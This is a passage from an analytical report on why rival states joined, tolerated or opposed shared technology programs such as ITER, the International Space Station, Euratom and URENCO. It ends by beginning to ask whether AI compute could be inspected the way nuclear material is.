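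ITER's cost is hard to state because members agreed in advance on a value for each component, and each then pays whatever its own components actually cost. This protects them from one another's overruns, but it also means that nobody adds up the real total. Europe's figures show the rising cost most clearly. Its estimate for construction was €6.6 billion in 2010 (Research Professional News, 2014) and had risen by 82 percent, to about €12 billion, by 2018 (Research Professional News, 2018). *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the EU's auditors put the European contribution at €25.8 billion. Evroux gives only €18 billion to €22 billion for building the entire reactor. Europe pays less than half of that, so the auditors must be counting much more than construction.

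The delays have also created a legal problem. The agreement took effect in October 2007 and lasts 35 years. The members' council may extend it by at most ten years, to 2052, but the new plan runs to 2059. Finishing the plan under the same agreement would require all seven members to ratify an amendment, so any one of them could block it.

Progress has been better since the 2024 reset. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the nine modules almost six months early. They lowered the seventh into place on November 25 and 26. According to Xinhua, the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, and welders will then close the ring.

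### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union excluded Russian state institutions from several of its research programs, but Russia stayed in ITER. That November, Russia shipped one of the reactor's six ring-shaped magnets, which is nine meters wide, to France (Euronews, *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France*, 2022). EU auditors warned that Russia's involvement could cause delays and extra costs, while the project's managers told Science|Business that Russia was keeping its commitments. In October 2024, ITER's director-general admitted to "some difficulties", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

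European governments had no legal way to remove Russia. The agreement contains no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia would have to ratify any amendment that added one. Europe's member, Euratom, cannot leave because it is the host. Any other member has been free to leave since 2017, but it would still owe its full share of the construction cost.

Russia's partners also needed its components. Alain Bécoulet, a deputy director-general of ITER, said in December 2026 that the project could not go ahead without Russia, which provides some parts that no other member makes (Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026)). He was speaking to a Russian state news agency at a congress in St. Petersburg, where saying otherwise would have been awkward, but the claim is plausible for a machine designed around each member's parts. This dependence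 may be weakening, since a member probably has the most leverage before it delivers, and Xinhua reports that all the large components for the reactor's core have now arrived.

Some Europeans object to the exception. In May 2025 three conservative members of the European Parliament asked how the Commission planned to end Russia's participation, according to the campaign site Leave Russia. *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), from Ukraine's European Pravda, complains that Russia has strengthened its position as a supplier of critical parts. These objections have some force, because the work supports Russian institutes and factories during the war. But stopping it would also have hurt Europe more than any other member, because Europe is the largest contributor.

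### The national programs alongside ITER

All of ITER's members also pursue fusion outside the project. China's Academy of Sciences aims to generate electricity from fusion by around 2030, and South Korea wants a demonstration reactor by 2035. If either meets its target, it will do so before ITER runs on deuterium and tritium. Private investment in fusion reached €8.6 billion in 2025, with 53 percent in the United States and 34 percent in China, according to figures that Evroux collects. France announced a ten-year fusion strategy in November 2026, and the European Commission published its own on December 2. The EU's energy commissioner had said at the ITER site in September that he wanted the Union to be the first to commercialize fusion (ITER Organization's *European Commission visit*).

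The members could share ITER while competing elsewhere because none of them expected it to produce a decisive advantage soon, least of all a military one. By contrast, the United States has never invited Russia or China to jointly run the National Ignition Facility, which exists largely to study nuclear weapons without testing them. The facility is the main American laboratory for inertial fusion, a branch of fusion research that governments kept secret in 1958. The United States declassified much of this research in 1993. In 2022 the facility became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. In 2025 the United States spent about €589 million on inertial fusion and €143 million on ITER.

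High cost gave ITER's members a reason to look for partners, and the lack of an early military benefit let them accept rivals. The United States could afford the ignition facility alone, but nobody was eager to pay for ITER alone. Cost also accounts well for Britain's change of mind around 1970 and the American withdrawal in 1998. But cost alone does not explain why the members accepted rivals, since governments have paid for far more expensive weapons programs without sharing them with their enemies.

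For the same reason, ITER is poor evidence that joint construction can calm a frightened rival. No government was threatening to bomb the ITER site at Cadarache, and a government that stayed out risked, at worst, falling behind in an energy technology that was decades away.

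## How did the space station join the United States and Russia but not China?

Governments argued over the International Space Station's cost, but few feared it as a weapon. In the early 1990s, the United States worried that Russia's unpaid rocket engineers might sell their skills to countries that wanted missiles. A place on the station was part of what it offered Russia in return for restraint. Russia is still a partner in late 2026, almost five years after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China has never been a partner in the station, although the United States accepted it as one in ITER.

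### How Russia came aboard

In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA, the American space agency, to build a permanently crewed station, and he invited friends and allies to take part. Canada, Japan and several European countries signed an agreement in 1988. Reagan did not invite the Soviet Union, which had its own station, Mir.

By 1993 NASA had spent billions of dollars designing a space station and had launched none of it. That June an attempt to cancel the station failed in the House of Representatives by one vote. Russia had what the program lacked, including long experience of keeping crews in orbit and a core module it was already building for a successor to Mir. NASA expected Russian help to save about $2 billion, though Congress's auditors reported the next year that new costs would probably offset the savings.

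The Clinton administration also wanted to support Russia's new government and keep its rocket engineers employed at home. In 1992, Russian authorities had already stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gave the foreign policy benefits as much weight as the technical ones. It also warned that future success would depend on Russia continuing to obey missile export controls.

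Those controls came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier countries to restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. It applies mainly to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. On September 2, 1993, Vice President Al Gore announced that Russia would join the station and follow the regime's rules. The United States would pay Russia $400 million for its cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008). A senior American official quoted in Pitts's *Agreements with Russia on MTCR, Space, Energy Discussed* (1993) called the Russian commitment a very good signal of reliability.

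The allied governments then met in Paris on October 16 to consider the American proposal, according to ESA's *Joint statement on potential Russian involvement in the Space Station* (1993). The Space Station Partnership (1993) formally invited Russia to join on December 6, and Russia accepted eleven days later.

### The rocket engines for India

A deal to sell rocket technology to India was an obstacle to Russia joining the station. In 1991 Glavkosmos, a Soviet trading agency for space technology, agreed to supply India with two cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make more. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which have to be kept extremely cold. India wanted the engines for launching heavy satellites. The United States said the sale broke the missile regime's rules and in 1992 imposed sanctions on both Glavkosmos and India's space agency.

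Russia gave way in July 1993 and froze the transfer of technology to India. Davis, an American official, said at a briefing reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists that India had received some information early on but no serious transfer of know-how, and that Russia might still deliver a few engines. Russia and India then rewrote the contract to cover up to nine engines, according to the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks arms exports. Russia eventually delivered seven, and India had to learn to build its own.

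Indian scientists thought the American objection was a pretext. They argued in the India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* that an engine this slow and difficult to fuel is useless for a missile that must be ready at short notice, and that no country had ever used one that way. Their case was good, because India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel and the country was developing them regardless. Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, gave the critics more evidence when he told a parliamentary hearing that dropping the contract would remove a potential competitor from the satellite-launching business. He also said that good relations with the United States would be worth about $600 million.

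So the bargain changed Russian behavior, at least over this contract. It worked in a case where a state agency had signed the deal openly, Moscow could stop the sale by changing the contract, and the sale was worth less to Moscow than the American business.

### What the partners agreed in 1998

Fifteen governments signed a new space station agreement in Washington on January 29, 1998. The agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), describes the partners' arrangement as a "genuine partnership" but gives the United States the lead role in overall management and coordination. The partners aim for consensus, and separate memoranda between NASA and each of the other agencies set out what happens when they cannot reach it.

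The negotiators first had to decide whether the station was a single object in law, a problem that the Russian jurist Zhukov (1999) calls a dilemma in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*. They chose to divide it. Under Article 5, each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them, and over its own nationals anywhere on board. For patent purposes, an invention made in a module counts as made in the country that registered it. Russia therefore did not have to put its equipment under foreign ownership, which Gromyko had found unacceptable in 1946.

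Under Article 19, partners normally share without restriction the data they need to connect their modules and keep the crew safe. They can mark more detailed design and manufacturing data for use only on the station, and they transfer classified material only if both sides agree. No partner has to break its own export laws. This is closer in spirit to URENCO's black-box plants than to ITER's shared licenses, since a partner needs to know how a Russian module docks but very little about how it was made. A country must continue to protect the data after it leaves.

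The station is for peaceful purposes, but under Article 9 the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of that module is peaceful. Russia cannot stop American military research in an American laboratory, or cut off shared resources, by calling the research unpeaceful. No inspectors check how the modules are used. The rule reflects how little a rival had to fear from a few crowded laboratories that other countries' astronauts could visit, though it seems lax compared with nuclear safeguards.

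Article 9 is stricter about outsiders. If a country that is not a partner wants to use a module, every partner has to agree.

Leaving the space station partnership is easier than leaving ITER. A partner needs to give only a year's notice, during which the others must try to agree with it on the terms of withdrawal. Canada built the robotic arm, which is classed as essential under the agreement. If Canada withdraws, it must also ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, in return for compensation. No such clause covers Russia, although its contribution was harder to do without. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner.

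### Russian engines and American electricity

The first module, Zarya, launched in November 1998. A Moscow factory built it and the United States paid for it. The Russian module Zvezda followed in July 2000, more than two years late because the Russian government had not provided the money. Zvezda provided the station's first living quarters and main engines.

A station 400 kilometers up still meets a trace of air, which lowers its orbit by an average of about 2 kilometers a month. To climb back, it has to gain about 1.13 meters a second of speed. For a 420-tonne station with engine exhaust leaving at roughly 2,900 meters a second, that takes about 420,000 × 1.13 / 2,900, or some 165 kilograms of propellant a month, which is a modest amount. Russia supplied engines in the right place, tanks that could be refilled in orbit, and Progress cargo ships to bring the fuel.

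The American side supplies most of the station's electricity from its solar arrays. It also has four gyroscopes, heavy spinning wheels that turn the station without using propellant. When the wheels reach their limit, Russian thrusters take over while the wheels reset.

| Function | In the station's first decade | By 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Mostly American | Mostly American |
| Orientation | American gyroscopes, Russian thrusters | The same |
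| Raising the orbit | Mainly Russian, with help from the shuttle and European cargo ships | Mainly Russian, with help from American cargo ships |
| Carrying crews | American shuttle and Russian Soyuz | American Dragon and Russian Soyuz |

The American and Russian halves of the station depend on each other in good part because this saved money, though some officials also valued it as a way to bind two rivals together. The core module, Zvezda, was available because Russia had begun building it for Mir's successor. The Russian half relies on American power partly because Russia never paid for the large power platform it had planned. Many in Congress wanted Russian parts to improve the station without becoming indispensable. NASA had the Naval Research Laboratory prepare a backup propulsion module in case Zvezda never arrived, but did not launch it.

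Neither side can use this dependence to do sudden harm to the other. Without boosts, the station would probably take a year or more to fall, which gives the others time to find another way to lift it. If either side tried to leave with its own modules, that would also be slow, because spacewalkers would have to undo connections not designed for easy removal.

### Did Russia stop helping other countries build missiles?

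Russia formally joined the missile regime in 1995. The same year, it signed a contract to finish Iran's Bushehr reactor for at least $800 million. In 1996 reports appeared that Russian organizations were helping Iran with ballistic missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the help included training, testing and laser equipment, machine tools, and technology for guidance, engines and fuel. In early 1998 the director of the CIA told the Senate that Russian help had put Iran's missile program further ahead than analysts had thought. That summer Iran test-flew the Shahab-3, which can reach Israel, though the missile's basic design came from North Korea.

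NASA paid Russia about $800 million for station work between 1994 and 1998, so the payments overlapped with the missile help. In 1999 the chairman of the House Science Committee said that organizations under the Russian Space Agency itself had been violating the export rules. This counts against the claim that station contracts kept the industry in compliance.

Congress responded with the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which both chambers passed unanimously and President Clinton signed in March 2000. It allowed sanctions on foreigners who helped Iran with missiles or weapons of mass destruction. Section 6 went further and banned American payments to the Russian government for the station, with exceptions such as saving the crew's lives, unless the president determined that:

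- Russia's policy was to oppose proliferation to Iran;
- Russia was making a sustained effort to find and stop transfers;
- neither the Russian space agency nor anything under it had made such a transfer for at least a year.

Neither Clinton nor George W. Bush made that determination. The shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew, and in 2004 Bush decided to retire the fleet in 2010. NASA would then depend on Soyuz to reach the station until a new American ship was ready, and from 2006 Russia expected payment for keeping a Soyuz docked as a lifeboat.

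In 2005 Congress exempted station payments from the ban until 2012, even though its bill, the *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (2005), opened by quoting an intelligence finding that Russian entities had continued their sensitive exports in the second half of 2003. *NASA Had No Choice But To Buy Soyuz Flights* (2006) reports that NASA then agreed to pay $43.6 million for one round trip. By the late 2010s a seat cost more than $80 million. In September 2008, weeks after Russian troops entered Georgia, Congress extended the exemption to 2016. A Soyuz took three years to build, so NASA could not wait for relations to improve.

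The law was supposed to give Washington leverage over Moscow, but US dependence on Soyuz reversed that leverage. The threat to stop paying was weak because the United States needed the rides more than Russia needed the money.

It is hard to say whether Russian missile assistance fell overall. The technology sale to India stopped, but help to Iran continued through at least 2006, when American intelligence was still reporting it. The Congressional Research Service finds that Russia became more cooperative over Iran's nuclear program in those years, for example by requiring Iran to return Bushehr's spent fuel. But that cooperation followed the discovery of Iran's secret plants and concerned reactors more than rockets.

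Defenders of the policy can reply that things might have been worse without it. Station money went mostly to large, established firms, and their engineers had less reason to go abroad. Researchers at George Washington University, who gathered ten specialists on Russia for a workshop in December 2000, wrote that isolating the effects of station participation was difficult but not impossible. Judging by the evidence since then, the policy probably kept some engineers in Russia and gave Moscow a reason to obey the rules when its own agencies were involved. Moscow still lacked the will, or perhaps the ability, to police every institute that had something to sell.

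### Why China stayed outside

In 1993 China had not flown an astronaut and had little to offer a station program that was short of money and experience. By the time it launched one, in 2003, American views of China had hardened. A congressional investigation in 1999 accused China of stealing American nuclear and missile secrets and found that American satellite companies had helped make Chinese rockets more reliable. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, scattering thousands of pieces of debris. Later that year a Chinese vice minister said his country hoped to join the station. Under Article 9, the United States could keep China out by not agreeing.

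The Obama administration was more open to contact, and NASA's head visited China in October 2010. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, set out to stop such contact. In April 2011 he put the Wolf Amendment into a spending law. It bars NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific authorization from Congress, and restricts official Chinese visits to NASA sites. Congress has kept renewing it, though later versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies in advance that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no officials implicated in human rights abuses.

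The amendment does not forbid projects with many members, so it alone did not keep China off the station. But it made the preparatory work between the two agencies nearly impossible.

Supporters of the Wolf Amendment had real reasons for concern. China's army runs its human spaceflight program, so a Chinese partner agency would have been a military one. The skills needed to approach and dock with a spacecraft are also useful for disabling a satellite. In 2012 NASA's inspector general told Congress that intruders using Chinese internet addresses had gained full access to important systems at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Wolf, a longtime critic of religious persecution in China, also did not want to reward its government with prestige.

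Critics point out that the same could be said of Russia, which had more missiles than China and a worse record of exporting to Iran than US officials were willing to admit. The 1998 agreement already had rules for working with a country that might misuse what it learned. The amendment also affected people it was not meant to cover. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese researchers away from an astronomy conference, some American scientists boycotted it, and Wolf himself said NASA had misread the law.

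Timing explains much of the difference between the two countries. Russia in 1993 was poor, friendly and ahead of the United States in long-duration flight, so its partners could expect to learn from it. They expected China to learn from them in 2011, because it was growing richer and catching up.

China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished the basic three-module version in late 2022. It had approved a program leading to a space station in 1992, before Russia was invited to join the international one, so the many critics who blame the amendment for Tiangong overstate the case. Because China was excluded, however, the United States had no astronauts aboard Tiangong, no agreed rules on data and no contracts to withhold. Exclusion may also have slowed China's engineers, but it evidently did not stop them. China now opens Tiangong to partners it chooses,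 and in 2025 it agreed to train astronauts from Pakistan.

### Crimea, Ukraine and the last years in orbit

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with Russia but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline, but Russia's Soyuz spacecraft kept carrying them. SpaceX, an American company, flew its first NASA crew in 2020 and ended Russia's monopoly on carrying crews to the station.

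The station partnership did not stop Russia's military from destroying an old satellite with a missile in November 2021. The debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to take shelter.

When Russia invaded Ukraine three months later, Rogozin, by then head of the space agency Roscosmos, asked publicly who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall. His successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Russia acted on neither threat. In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, so that each half of the station would always have someone aboard who could run it. That same month the European Space Agency ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover that had been nearly ready to launch. Europe could replace the rover's Russian parts, though doing so would take several years. Nobody could replace half of a station already in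 orbit. This contrast is good evidence that the partners kept the station going more because they physically depended on each other than out of goodwill.

In July 2026 Roscosmos's head, Dmitry Bakanov, announced that the two countries would operate the station jointly through 2030, two years longer than he had said the previous summer, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who was at Baikonur for a Soyuz launch, said the talks also touched on common technical standards for later stations. Звезда's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026) notes that the two sides signed nothing at the time. Bakanov told Sputnik that month that the crew exchanges would continue until the station retires, though NASA arranges them only a year to eighteen months ahead.

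The hardware may be a bigger danger than the politics. In June 2026 NASA ordered its astronauts to shelter and prepare for evacuation because air leaks were worsening, while it disagreed with Russia about how to repair the cracks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). Each partner is responsible for its own modules, so NASA cannot simply take over a repair on the Russian side. Turner's *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (2026) adds that the leaks complicate plans by NASA and Congress to keep the station until at least 2032, which is longer than Russia has agreed to stay.

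The United States and Russia also plan to bring the station down together. Controllers are due to start lowering it in 2028 and finish in 2030. Two Progress ships will keep it pointed the right way while an American vehicle pushes it, according to Kolinichenko (2026), in *МКС начнут сводить с орбиты в 2028 году*, and the two countries' space agencies still have to sign an agreement dividing the responsibility. According to the Russian newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta, the station cannot climb back once it drops to 280 kilometers.

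American companies hope to build a replacement with NASA's money, but in October Aviation Week's *Concerns Loom Amid Space Station Successor Program Delay* (2026) described doubts about the schedule and the budget. If the companies are late, Tiangong could for a time be the only permanently crewed station in orbit.

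## What separated the accepted programs from the rejected ones?

Rivals joined programs whose technology was far from a weapon, such as ITER and the International Space Station. Where the technology was close to a weapon, as in URENCO, only states that were already allies joined. The main exception is the Soviet Union's eventual acceptance of Euratom.

### Joining, acquiescing and refraining from force

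A rival can accept a program in three ways. It can join, as Russia joined the space station. It can stay outside but stop opposing the program, as the Soviet Union did with Euratom. Or it can keep opposing the program but refrain from force. Israel objected to the 2015 nuclear deal throughout but did not openly attack Iran's plants while the United States was in it.

The third outcome is weak evidence of acceptance, because states rarely attack nuclear plants anyway. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts a little over a dozen occasions since 1941, many of them during wars that had already begun. States also came close to attacking several other times. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's bomb program, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved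 a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, which India called off at the last minute. Neither the United States nor India had accepted the program it left alone. American officials thought the drawbacks of an attack were too great, and Indian officials feared international condemnation.

Such fears may not hold back a state that feels seriously threatened. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear plants or seriously considered doing so. They found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not deter attackers, and that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use a bomb or become more aggressive.

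The individual cases fit this finding if the consequences of an attack matter mostly to states with less at stake. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor, and he declined because he expected "severe blowback". Israel had more to fear from Syria and bombed the reactor itself that September. International approval mainly increases the diplomatic damage a state would suffer for attacking a program, so it would probably do least to restrain the rival that is most afraid.

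### The cases compared

Euratom and URENCO each have two rows here, because they had to satisfy nervous members as well as the Soviet Union.

| Program | Main rival | Closeness to a weapon | Who stood to gain from a collapse | What the rival could check | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan | Soviet Union, offered membership | Included bombs | Both powers, which could keep their own programs | American plants, but late in the schedule | Refused |
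| Euratom, among members | France, a member | Close | Supporters of national programs | German civil material, through Euratom | Joined |
| Euratom, from outside | Soviet Union, not a member | Close | Soviet Union | At first nothing, later IAEA findings | Opposed, then acquiesced |
| URENCO, among members | Netherlands and Britain, members | Close | Other suppliers | Plants and exports, through a joint committee | Joined |
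| URENCO, from outside | Soviet Union, not a member | Close | Soviet Union, as a supplier | IAEA findings | Refrained from force |
| Fuel banks | Western governments, as sponsors | Fuel only, but users may keep centrifuges | Nobody in particular | The stock and declared plants | Iran kept enriching |
| Osirak | Israel, not a member | Disputed | Israel | IAEA findings | Attacked |
| Iran's plants under the 2015 deal | Israel, not a member | About a year from bomb material | Opponents of any Iranian enrichment | IAEA findings | Refrained from open attack until after the US left |
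| Gulf consortium | Israel, not included | Close | Opponents of any Iranian enrichment | Probably IAEA findings | Never built; Iran's own plants attacked |
| ITER | United States, Russia and China, members | Far | Competing fusion projects, slightly | Shared work on site | Joined and stayed |
| Space station, with Russia | Russia, a member | Far, though rocket skills are close | Neither side | Shared crews and connecting systems | Joined and stayed |
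| Space station, without China | China, kept out | The same | China's own station, slightly | Public information | Built its own station |

### Inspection

Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements and concluded that strong inspection powers were vital to the ones that worked. Their negative example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, a University of Maryland paper, similarly calls safeguards an indispensable condition of civil nuclear cooperation. It says the only substitute would be some form of international ownership.

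Euratom best supports the explanation that rivals accepted programs whose inspections they could trust, since Moscow would not rely on Euratom's inspectors until the IAEA could check them. The strongest case against it is Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed even though it was under IAEA safeguards. The 2025 bombing of Natanz is a weaker counterexample because the IAEA's board had just found Iran in breach of its obligations, and inspections can't reassure a rival when their findings are bad.

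No inspectors check ITER or the space station for military use, yet their members accepted each other. Inspection therefore seems necessary mainly when a technology is close to a weapon, and even then it may not satisfy a rival.

### Membership of the rival

URENCO is the best case for membership because a wary partner could change what the others did. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil uranium that URENCO would enrich. According to *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Scheinman, 2004; first published in 1981), the contract put no limits on extracting or storing the plutonium that would form in the fuel. The Dutch government objected, and West Germany had to negotiate a new agreement that placed any such plutonium in international storage.

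The Dutch had this influence because the three governments decided unanimously, so no partner could take a significant step without the other two, whatever its share of a plant. The partners had first planned to own every plant equally, but by 1981 each plant was 90 percent nationally owned. Scheinman thought this made the plants far less multinational than the founders had intended.

The Baruch Plan is evidence that membership doesn't explain which programs were accepted, because a seat is worth much less to a rival that expects to be outvoted.

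The argument is also somewhat circular, because a state that joins has usually already decided that it can tolerate the program. Its membership may be more a result of acceptance than a cause.

### Assured benefits

The space station partnership since 2022 is the clearest example of benefits keeping rivals together, because if Russia or the United States had left, both would have lost a working station. ITER's members also have little to gain from its collapse, because they have already paid for parts that are useless without the others.

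Fuel banks are the clearest failure. A joint study by the American and Russian academies, published by the National Academy of Sciences, describes the aim of such schemes as eliminating "one motive" for acquiring enrichment and reprocessing technology. Iran, which had other motives, kept its centrifuges.

A program's benefits also have to last. Scheinman describes Eurochemic, a European consortium set up in the 1950s to extract plutonium from spent fuel. It closed in 1974 when it faced competition from larger national plants in its member countries. Scheinman argues that a multinational venture has to make basic economic sense unless its members have some other compelling reason to keep it. The Gulf consortium would have had to rely on other reasons, mainly its members' wish to avoid a war.

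Businesses and governments may also want different things from a shared plant. A 1997 symposium, cited by the IAEA's 2005 expert group, blamed earlier failures on this difference. Governments wanted political legitimacy and public support, while the nuclear industry wanted technically feasible, profitable projects.

In these cases, offering benefits worked better for keeping a partner than for winning over a state that feared for its security. In a partial exception, Russia dropped most of its rocket deal with India in exchange for a place on the space station, but the India deal mattered little to Russia's defense.

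### Backing by a dominant power

Euratom fits this explanation best, because the United States could use its allies' need for fuel and protection to win their agreement.

American backing did not save the Baruch Plan and probably made the Soviet Union more suspicious. The 2015 Iran deal was vulnerable because it depended on a backer that could withdraw its support.

Even allies sometimes refused offers to share nuclear technology. In 1971 the United States offered to share enrichment technology with a multinational consortium, but members would have had to commit to building a plant before seeing the classified information they needed to judge the offer. Scheinman writes that the Europeans saw this as a ploy to keep them dependent on American fuel. In 1974 the United States dropped the conditions that had caused offense and added centrifuges to the offer, but by then URENCO and Eurodif were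 under way and there was little interest.

A dominant power's influence can also shrink. A Belfer Center policy brief warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry leaves the United States less able to use reactor sales to enforce rules against nuclear weapons. The cases suggest that a dominant power can bring its allies into a program and pay some of the cost, but cannot vouch for the program to its rivals.

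### Distance from military use

Distance from military use fits more of the cases than any of the other four explanations. ITER is the best example, since its members agreed to share their results without an inspectorate. Distance from military use also helps explain why Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear plants in 2025 but not while the United States was in the 2015 deal.

The main counterexample to this explanation is URENCO, whose plants could in theory make material for thousands of bombs. Iran based its first centrifuges on stolen URENCO designs, but governments bombed Iran's plant at Natanz, while no one threatened URENCO's plant at Almelo.

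Whether a program was accepted depended mostly on who owned the technology. Fuhrmann finds that attacks on nuclear facilities are considerably more likely when the two states have fought before and the target is authoritarian. Israel, for example, did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. The United States also treated countries differently within the same project, welcoming Russia to the space station and keeping China out.

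### Does civil nuclear help lead to weapons programs?

Sharing a technology to win acceptance can also spread the means to misuse it. *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (Pollack 2011) asks whether there has been a bigger disaster for nonproliferation than URENCO, and lists Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea among the countries that ended up with its centrifuge technology. It also traces North Korea's reprocessing technology to Eurochemic, which had published plant blueprints by 1970. Eurochemic was meant to spread knowledge among its members, and Scheinman considers it a success by that measure.

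Scholars disagree about whether ordinary civil assistance has the same effect. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) found a similar link between the IAEA's technical aid on the fuel cycle and weapons programs.

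Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors instead. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear energy programs and never pursued a weapon. Miller also compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000:

| | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year | Number of starts this implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
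| Reactor running or under construction | 780 | 0.51 percent | 4 |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20 percent | 11 |
| Reactor running | 592 | 0.17 percent | 1 |
| No reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25 percent | 14 |

The first comparison seems to support Fuhrmann, but it rests on four weapons program starts, and one of them is Iran, whose reactor project was dormant at the time. The difference shrinks when Miller accounts for wealth and industrial capacity. Countries with energy programs then have about 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons program, a difference that could be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power because weapons programs are so rare.

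Among countries that tried to build a bomb after 1954, four of the nine with nuclear energy programs succeeded, compared with three of the eight without them. The size of this small gap depends on how Miller classifies North Korea. If it counts as having had an energy program, the success rates become 50 percent for countries with programs and about 29 percent for those without.

Miller argues that reactors make a country easier to watch and punish. They attract inspectors and spies, and most countries depend on foreign companies to fuel them. A secret program avoids both problems. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq, and judged that Iraq's chance of a weapons capability by the 1990s depended critically on getting a large reactor from abroad. Iraq turned to secret enrichment instead. In 2005 the IAEA's experts agreed that states wanting the bomb had historically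 pursued it directly through dedicated programs, though they noted that a few had drawn on civil plants.

Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often slow a developing country's progress toward a weapon.

Fuhrmann and Miller partly measure different things, so both could be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors such as Osirak. It is also hard to rule out that governments already interested in a bomb sought more foreign help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was. A foreign-built power station probably adds little risk, but Khan's theft is a strong reason to think that access to enrichment technology adds much more.

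### Few cases and missing failures

Twelve cases are few for testing five explanations, which could combine in 32 ways even if each were a simple yes or no. The cases are also not independent, since the Soviet Union or Israel is the main rival in half of them.

Most failed ideas are also missing from the record. UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* covers about a dozen proposals. Governments carried out only a few of them, none of which required a new enrichment plant. Because governments tend to build what they expect others to accept, a study of finished programs makes shared ownership look more acceptable than it is. The two American offers of the 1970s are useful because they show the kind of plan that is usually missing.

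The consortia that succeeded had an easier task. Scheinman found that technologically advanced West European countries with common interests had formed almost all the multinational nuclear ventures of the time, mainly for economic and technical reasons. None required its members to give up their own research on the technology. Scheinman concluded that a multinational institution can reinforce a consensus but cannot replace one.

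American protection may explain much of that consensus. Miller warns that countries with nuclear energy programs may have less reason to want a bomb because they have nuclear-armed allies. The inspectors and committees of Euratom and URENCO may likewise have added little to what NATO was already doing. A shared enrichment plant among states with no common protector would be a better test, but there has never been one. Iran's share in Eurodif came closest, but Iran had neither the plant nor the technology.

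Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a way around the shortage of cases. They treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so they look for evidence in the decisions made along the way as well as in the result. In the case of Euratom, Moscow's position changed when the inspection terms did. That is better evidence that inspection mattered than the final outcome alone, though the end of the plan for a NATO nuclear force probably mattered too.

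## Can AI be counted and inspected as uranium can?

In the nuclear cases, inspection could reassure a rival because inspectors can weigh and sample uranium and compare the results with the operator's records. A government that feared another country's AI project would want a similar check, and several researchers have proposed an "IAEA for AI" to provide one. In Belfield's 2024 version, an international agency would monitor how states regulate their AI companies, and states without approved rules could not import advanced chips.

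Most of these proposals treat compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, as the counterpart of fissile material. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A FLOP count measures how much work machines have done, so it is closer to separative work, the equivalent measure for uranium enrichment, than to uranium itself.

| Step of control | Uranium | AI |
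| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw material | Natural uranium, found in many countries | Advanced chips, from very few suppliers |
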